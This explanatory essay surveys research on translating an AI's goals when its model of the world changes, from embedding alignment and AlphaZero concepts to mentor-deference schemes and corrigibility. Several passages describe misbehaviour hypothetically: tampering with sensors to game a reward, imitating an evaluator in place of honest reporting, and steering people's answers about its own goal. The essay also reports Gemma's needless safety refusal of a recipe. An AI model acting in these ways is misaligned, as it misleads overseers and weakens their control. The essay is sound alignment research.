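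The rotation's simplicity matters because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can find any algorithm in a network of random numbers. A rotation can't do that because it only turns the whole space, so the structure it matches must already have been in both models. Dar's result also doesn't conflict with the poor agreement about distances between pictures and text, because these models all learned from text.

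A robot couldn't use structure alone to tell which of two identical rooms was which. Dar's success suggests that the embeddings of ordinary text have few symmetries of that kind, at least among large clusters, so the strong incommensurability thesis looks implausible for these models. They are an easy case, though, because they are more like two people who learned English from different books than like Aristotle and Newton. Jha and colleagues limit their own conjecture to networks with the same training objective and the same type of data.

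Successfully translating between embeddings also doesn't determine what they represent. Landau and Keren argue that matching structure can't show why a state represents one thing and not another. If two AIs each have a state that fits both diamonds and webcam images of diamonds, a translator would match the two states perfectly, and the translated goal would be as ambiguous as the original.

### From captions to pictures

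In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of aligning pictures with text without any paired examples. Like Dar, they matched clusters first and then found a rotation. Across pairings of seven vision models with three language models, an average of 15.4% of the wrong captions ended up closer to a picture than the right one, compared with 50% for random guessing. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, the figure was less than 0.1%.

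That is poor for finding a particular caption but useful for sorting pictures into categories. With ten categories to choose from, the aligned models were right 47 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The method still worked when the pictures and captions came from separate collections, so it wasn't just recovering a hidden pairing within one dataset, though the average error rose to 0.236.

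The method succeeded only where the two geometries were already similar. Across pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, a standard measure of similarity accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in success. Researchers need matching samples to calculate that measure, and without them they can't yet reliably tell whether an alignment is likely to be good.

An agent that replaces its own model can run the old and new models on the same stored sensor readings, which gives it one pair per reading. Even a few pairs help. Schnaus and colleagues found that existing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to perform as well as their method did with none, and that their method improved further when they added pairs. An agent could therefore probably do better than the results without pairs suggest.

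### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They expect that even concepts that seem shared, such as whether a review is positive, would differ on closer inspection. Their most famous example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They think the move, which surprised experts, came from a pattern that people had never noticed.

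They also reject the idea that the gap will close as models grow. Tiny input changes that people find meaningless can drastically change a model's answer. They expect this to continue, and add that machines which surpass us must, by definition, do things we don't yet know how to do. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a program can beat us by calculating further with the same concepts.

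One proposed remedy is to invent words. Researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, using examples of better and worse responses. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Google's Gemma model never produced an answer of the right length in the test when the request used "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. Another new word asked for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having found a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing passes 99 per cent after 40. The new word greatly increased the variety of its guesses.

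Neither result is evidence that people lack a concept the machine has. Gemma failed to follow the instruction "at least 600 words," which is clear English. The experiments show that a model can have an ability that our usual words don't trigger. This matters for instructing the model, but it isn't incommensurability.

In a third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues went in the other direction. They trained a word on the responses that Gemma rated highest and lowest, so that the word would stand for what Gemma rates as a good answer. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave an enthusiastic recipe. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to help and warned about hazardous ingredients. On average, Gemma rated the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" answers 3.2. This difference is modest, but the refusal is revealing because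 few people would consider a safety warning the opposite of a good recipe.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, though perhaps at great length. If so, lacking a word for a concept is only inconvenient, because a long description is enough to define a goal. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of a real mismatch. The researchers asked models to explain their new words in plain English, then put each explanation into a prompt to check whether it had the same effect as the word. Some explanations contained what they call "machine-only synonyms", which affect the model much as the new word does but seem unrelated to a human reader. A programmer who wrote a goal in English could therefore use some words that mean something else to the model.

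### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so shared human data can't explain any match between its concepts and people's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. They searched for a direction in the network's internal space along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected ones at every step, and treated that direction as a candidate concept.

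To filter the candidates, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

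The four grandmasters, all of whom had held world titles, first tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves, and all did better on further positions. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional chess principles.

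So people can learn at least some machine concepts that have no name in any human language. The grandmasters learned them from examples, much as Kuhn thought historians learn an old science. But these were four of the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that were teachable, so their result provides little evidence about the concepts they discarded, some of which were already familiar or applied to only one position.

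### One agent before and after

Most of these studies compare two networks side by side, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis replaces a model that has turned out to be wrong. Two text-embedding models aren't rival theories, and neither contains a concept like phlogiston that the other has abandoned. If one did, a high average score might not reveal it.

Matching concepts also don't imply matching goals. One chess program could play to win and another to lose with the same understanding of the board. A good φ makes it possible to carry $U$ into the new model, but that is a separate step, which none of these experiments took.

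The lessons that Schut and colleagues gave to an earlier version of AlphaZero come closest to a test of translating goals into new concepts, since they involved the same system at two stages of learning. But AlphaZero's goal is to win, and the rules of chess define winning in terms of pieces on a board, which every version receives as input, so the goal didn't need translating when the concepts AlphaZero used to pursue it changed.

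For a real test, researchers would give the earlier version a goal that depended on one of its own internal concepts, such as its estimate of how safe its king is. They could translate that estimate into the later version's terms, have the later version pursue it, and check whether the earlier version would still rate the resulting positions as safe. They would need to include positions the earlier version never reached in training, because a stronger player trying to maximize the estimate may well find them.

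## What each answer means for teaching an AI its goals

Programmers have to decide how to teach an AI its goal before anyone knows how the AI's concepts will change. If they think the goal can't be translated faithfully into new concepts, their best option is to build an AI that never needs to translate it.

### Goals about sensory inputs

The simplest way to avoid translation is to define the goal over the AI's sensory inputs. AIXI does this with its reward signal, so its goal stays the same through any change of theory.

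But the signal is only a proxy for what builders want, and de Blanc warns that the agent may try to manipulate it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that tries to minimize the carbon dioxide readings from a network of sensors. It could cut emissions or tamper with the sensors. An AI that knew nothing about how sensors work could hardly tamper with them, so a better model can change what the AI does even though its goal stays the same.

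It is also hard to make such an agent care about anything beyond its inputs. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that predict its next input. Programmers know what a program's output means, because it predicts the signal from the agent's webcam. But even if the program modeled every atom in the room, nobody would know the model's format or how to count the diamonds in it.

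### The diamond maximizer

Another way to avoid translation is to keep the AI's ontology fixed. Suppose programmers who know about atoms, but not about nuclei, want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They allow it to consider only universes made of classical atoms. Every atom in these universes has a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The AI can measure diamond by counting the type-6 atoms that are bonded to exactly four others of type 6. It weights each possible universe by how well that universe predicts the signal from its camera, and takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond.

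All the hypotheses have the same format, so the goal never needs translating, but none of them describes our universe. After quantum experiments, the AI therefore comes to believe that a giant computer produces its camera's input, and it pursues diamond outside that computer.

Arbital points out that this AI behaves exactly like one that believes in quantum physics but is indifferent among all quantum universes. If every quantum universe has the same value c, the expected value of an action a is

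$$P(\text{quantum})\,c + \sum_{w\ \text{classical}} P(w)\,U(w, a).$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The classical universes therefore determine everything the AI does, even if their total probability is one in a trillion. The temperature agent that scored every state zero had no reason to act, but this AI would act for the sake of universes that almost certainly don't exist, and might do anything to ours in the process.

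Programmers now know about quantum fields, but people have known about them for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the example is misleading, because diamond is so easy to define that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand, which won't work for any realistic goal. That criticism of the example is fair, but the same mistake is possible with a learned model. Programmers might train a small detector to recognize diamonds in an AI's internal states, then leave it unchanged while the AI goes on learning.

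A milder strategy is to keep the old model only to score the sensor readings that the new model predicts. This could work if the old model gets only readings it can explain, such as those from scales and scratch tests, and not the results of quantum experiments.

### Handing control to people

An AI can also leave hard cases to people, and several recent papers try to work out when it should. One of them, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), considers an agent that can either act or ask a mentor at each step. The agent's score for each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so it can't safely learn by trial and error. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less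 and less often.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts by itself in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. But how close two states are depends on which features the agent measures. An agent that ignored density would treat a carbon-14 diamond like an ordinary one and not ask about it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) avoids measuring distance by making the agent pessimistic. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers let it believe that rewards could fall to −L. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Suppose L is 99 and a familiar plan is worth 0.9. A new plan promises a reward of 1 for ever, but with probability p it leads to −99 for ever. The new plan is worth 1 − 100p, so the agent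 rejects it if p is above 0.1 per cent. When even the best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also proved that its own plans will never cause an event that a sufficiently short program could recognize unless a mentor has caused such an event before. This guarantee is attractive in an ontological crisis because nobody has to translate anything. However, it doesn't cover dangers that take a long program to describe, and the agent is a mathematical ideal, like AIXI.

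Without a mentor, the agent's only safe option may be to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) models an agent that can abstain and get 0, or act and get at most 1, with no limit on how much it can lose. In this model, similar inputs have similar outcomes. Plaut proved that if every input is far from anything in the agent's past data, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting is worthwhile.

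The strong incommensurability thesis implies a situation much like this, because nothing in the new ontology would have an equivalent in the old one. The agent would then always depend on its mentors, who would need to know what it should do. But if the mentors can say which of the new states serve the old goal, they have translated it. Deference is therefore a better strategy for someone who thinks translation is difficult than for someone who thinks it is impossible.

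### Choosing between two candidate goals

If several translations fit equally well, the AI can keep more than one. Suppose its goal is to keep an office warm, and it learns that warmth could mean the temperature of the air or how warm people feel. Running the radiators would satisfy both meanings. Sending everyone home and sealing the building to hold the air at exactly the right temperature would satisfy only the first, and giving everyone a heated seat would satisfy only the second.

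| Action | Value if warmth is air temperature | Value if warmth is how people feel | Average at equal odds | Average at 80 per cent for air temperature | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the radiators | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Seal the building | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Heat the seats | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.1 |

Running the radiators is best on average if the AI puts the probability that warmth means air temperature between 25 and 70 per cent. At 80 per cent, sealing the building is best on average, although it is worthless to anyone who wanted to feel warm. Under the worst-case rule, running the radiators is best whatever the probability.

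The AI could also ask people which goal they meant. If they say air temperature, it seals the building and scores 1. If they say how they feel, it heats the seats and scores 0.9. At equal odds, the average score is 0.95, so the answer is worth 0.25 more than running the radiators, minus any loss from asking. At 80 per cent for air temperature, the answer is worth only 0.18. Arbital also recommends asking instead of maximizing a mixture, especially when the candidate goals favour different strategies.

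These calculations treat the odds as the probability that a translation is correct. If Quine was right, there may be no correct translation, and the odds are just weights that someone chose. An AI that asks people how to translate their goal would then learn what they decide rather than which translation is correct. Their decision may still be worth having because the goal is theirs.

Averaging also depends on the scale. If the AI multiplied every value in the air temperature column by ten, sealing the building would win at equal odds, averaging 5 against 3.85 for the radiators. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests adding the logarithms of the values instead. Rescaling one candidate then doesn't change the ranking. Sealing the building is ruled out unless the AI is certain that air temperature is the right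 candidate, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Armstrong calls this kind of caution a placeholder, not a complete method. It works for goals that can both be satisfied fairly well at once, such as human flourishing and making paperclips, but it doesn't help when the candidates are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined two candidates for the goal of a high bank balance. Under one, the balance should always be high. Under the other, it should be low once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, no outcome can satisfy both. Armstrong would ignore the second candidate unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it. That seems right, but it relies on a judgment about which features are relevant, as he admits.

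### A test with a coin

Armstrong has tested part of this approach in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent went right, sometimes jumping against the far wall with the coin visible behind it.

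They then let another agent explore 50 of the new levels without rewards. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw with the training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50 per cent |
| Standard agent | 59.13 per cent |
| Agent that maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.42 per cent |
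| Agent told which candidate is correct | 71.70 per cent |

A person only had to choose between two pictures to tell the last agent which goal was correct. That one answer was enough to improve on the cautious mixture, as in the office example. But this agent also practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, which may account for some of its advantage. The algorithm is proprietary, and the game is easier than an ontological crisis because its designers knew all along that the goal was to get the coin.

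When designers know what they want in the cases that distinguish the candidates, they can include those cases in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes this approach and assumes that the reward is reliable in those cases. It acknowledges that real rewards may be wrong there, and suggests that future methods treat the goal as unsettled in them. For example, the programmers may not have decided what to reward with carbon-14.

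### Noticing when a concept splits

If most of a goal carries over, the AI can translate it term by term and ask only about the terms that cause trouble. Armstrong calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering", and extending them to the new situation "concept extrapolation". Franklin and colleagues give the example of death, which people used to define as the heart stopping. A stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so it didn't matter which of these the definition mentioned. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients.

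To notice a split, an AI needs to know which features can vary independently. In a simple case Armstrong described on AXRP, an AI learns to classify pictures that show the same digit twice, one above the other, as "zero" or "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the AI could use hundreds of others, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. If it later sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, which gives it two candidate features worth considering. If it instead sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it needs other candidates.

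This partly answers Quine, because the AI can ignore differences between candidates until something in the world separates them. It doesn't help with differences that the AI's sensors can't detect.

A model can also change a great deal without splitting a goal. The ideal gas law gives the same pressure for equal amounts of any gas at the same temperature and volume, but a more accurate law gives slightly different pressures for helium and carbon dioxide. An AI that has to keep a tank below a certain pressure should revise its predictions when it adopts the more accurate law, but its goal is as clear as before.

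The office example suggests a test for whether a split matters. If candidate $U_i$ has probability $p_i$, the gain from asking is

$$\sum_i p_i \max_a U_i(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i U_i(a).$$

The gain was 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25 for the office. If all the candidates recommend the same action, the gain is zero and the AI can carry on, as it can with the two kinds of mass at low speeds. The test fails if the right candidate isn't on the list.

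Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that some concepts have only one real successor in a new theory, while others have several. The successors of temperature include both the physicist's definition and the neuroscience of feeling hot or cold. He thinks concepts in physics usually have one clear successor, though physicists may have discarded others along the way. The example of rest mass and relativistic mass suggests that this caveat is warranted.

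Arbital proposes translating goals with a program that searches any new model for things that fit a description. To find carbon, the program might look for things that are made of six each of three kinds of particle and can bond to four similar things. Programmers could rerun the search whenever the model changed. The model would have to be in a searchable format, such as a network of causes and effects, rather than an arbitrary program.

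This search would find carbon-12, which has six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, but miss carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. The description therefore determines whether a carbon-14 diamond counts.

Ordinary goals may need less translation. A realistic AI would think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms only when it does chemistry. If a new theory of atoms didn't change its concept of a wing, its goals about aeroplanes wouldn't need to be translated.

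### Extending a concept automatically

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a machine could extend human concepts by itself after learning from a narrow set of easy examples. A hypothetical method would take an AI's model of the world and some cases that people have labelled, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. It would then produce a reporter, a program that reads the AI's internal states and answers the same question in new cases.

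1. Safety: the reporter never says yes when the true answer is no.
2. Generalization: the reporter says yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

These conditions are stronger than they sound, because programmers could add the new yes cases to the easy ones and run the method again. If they could always find a model with enough information for the next step, they could repeat the process until it covered every case, however strange.

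Sceptics doubt this, because extending a concept to a strange case can depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because it couldn't live on any food on earth. The same change wouldn't make a diamond any worse. The labels for the easy cases don't cover mirror images, so it is unclear where the method would get the information that the change matters for a dog but not for a diamond.

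Critics reply that this argument starts with questions that have a definite answer and ends with ones that may not. They say a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in the doubtful cases, and the AI could choose plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. The sceptics answer that the reporter could recognize the doubtful cases only if it already knew what people care about. For example, someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't see anything doubtful about the dog.

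The sceptics had hoped to find a proof that principled translation is impossible, but they did not. The dog example shows how a concept can fail without warning. Asking a further question, such as whether the dog will be able to eat, would reveal the problem without any theory of human values, but someone has to think of that question.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about developers who want an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things they can't check. The developers can only reward answers they judge correct. Suppose an AI is trained to say whether pieces of code work, and an engineer labels all the training examples correctly. An honest AI would get a perfect score, but so would an AI that predicted what the engineer would say. The two would differ only on code with bugs too subtle for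 the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues proved that if a training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator, even if every evaluation in training is correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, any fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator.

The proof assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so this problem would remain even if φ were perfect. Friedl and colleagues say that without this assumption, it might be hard even to define an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model. The theorem rules out being certain of success, but success is still possible. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by examining their internal workings.

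### Learning how people revise their concepts

If translation is a choice that people make for reasons, an AI needs to learn how people change their concepts as well as how they use them now. Arbital compares the carbon-14 question with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We are used to caring about whole human minds, but minds turn out to have parts, and chimpanzees have only some of them. They can plan and feel empathy but lack the full structure of human language. Someone who knew every fact about chimpanzee brains would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, and might draw on almost any part of their own values to decide.

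An AI could learn from history which revisions people came to accept, but not that these were the only acceptable ones. Armstrong's example on AXRP is the statement that "all men are created equal", which eventually helped to justify votes for women. The men who wrote it didn't intend this, but he thinks the one led fairly directly to the other. He also describes equality before the law as a simple principle that people distilled from many conflicting feelings about fairness, and thinks they might arrive at a different one if they started again.

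Armstrong lists several ways to extend values, including using idealized human feedback, starting from particular values, and starting from meta-preferences. He says nobody knows yet which will work.

Feedback from people can also be wrong, and an AI may need to work out what they would say if they knew more. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to teach this by telling a language model how reliable its feedback was. In one experiment, the model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and it could earn rewards for agreeing with wrong answers. A label stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. In the test, the label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a kind the model had never seen in training. The model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without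 labels. The 21.6 per cent is an average over nine runs, and the method failed in three of them.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted writing, with labels that stated the slant, and then asked it to be unbiased. It was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. The original model, before any slanted training, managed 82 per cent, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

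Both models had probably learned what correct addition and unbiased writing are before the experiments began. The method might not work nearly as well for a question such as what people would want if they understood a new theory of the mind, because the AI has no examples of people who understand it.

People's answers also depend on what they think is happening. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore looks for translations that fit both the features of the world and the beliefs people form from their observations. If people approve of a plan because a camera misled them, the AI shouldn't conclude that they value the misleading picture. People may also need to learn one of the AI's concepts, perhaps through a new word, before they can answer its question.

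### Who decides

Someone also needs the authority to settle the revision. For people this is often a legislature, and Franklin and colleagues point out that much of parliaments' legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. A police AI that was unsure whether someone whose heart has stopped is dead could wait for a new legal definition of death. It is less clear who should decide for an AI that works in many countries, or one that finds new ambiguities every minute.

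The AI must also be able to identify who has authority over it. Arbital warns that the same crisis could affect the AI's concept of its programmers. If it defined them as things made of carbon atoms and then found only quantum fields, it couldn't identify whom to ask. The commenter on the page thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method again under a new theory. This is a good reply for changes in physics, but it is less helpful if the company that built the AI splits in two and both halves claim to be in charge.

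An AI that asks people to choose its goal may also prefer one answer to another. In the office example, the AI expects to score 1 if people say they meant air temperature and only 0.9 if they say they meant how they feel. If it cares about its final score, it has a reason to word the question so that people choose air temperature.

As one remedy, Arbital suggests that the AI treat the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past. It could then discover what people meant by "warm" but could not change the answer. This works if they meant one thing or the other. If they had never thought about the difference, there is no past fact to discover, and the goal depends on what they decide next.

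Research on corrigibility (accepting correction from people) has a similar problem. Armstrong told AXRP that many corrigibility methods remove an agent's old goal and install a new one, and that doing this safely takes special measures. He would prefer to give the agent, from the start, a process for extending its values, so that each revision could look in hindsight like learning more about the same goal. But he also thinks corrigibility itself depends on extending the concept of a well-intentioned assistant to machines much more capable than any human assistant.

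Programmers could instead specify in advance who will decide and how, much as a constitution does for new laws, and make following that procedure part of the goal. For example, they could require someone other than the AI to word the questions. The AI would still have to translate the procedure whenever its ontology changed, but that is probably a smaller task than translating everything people might use the procedure to decide.
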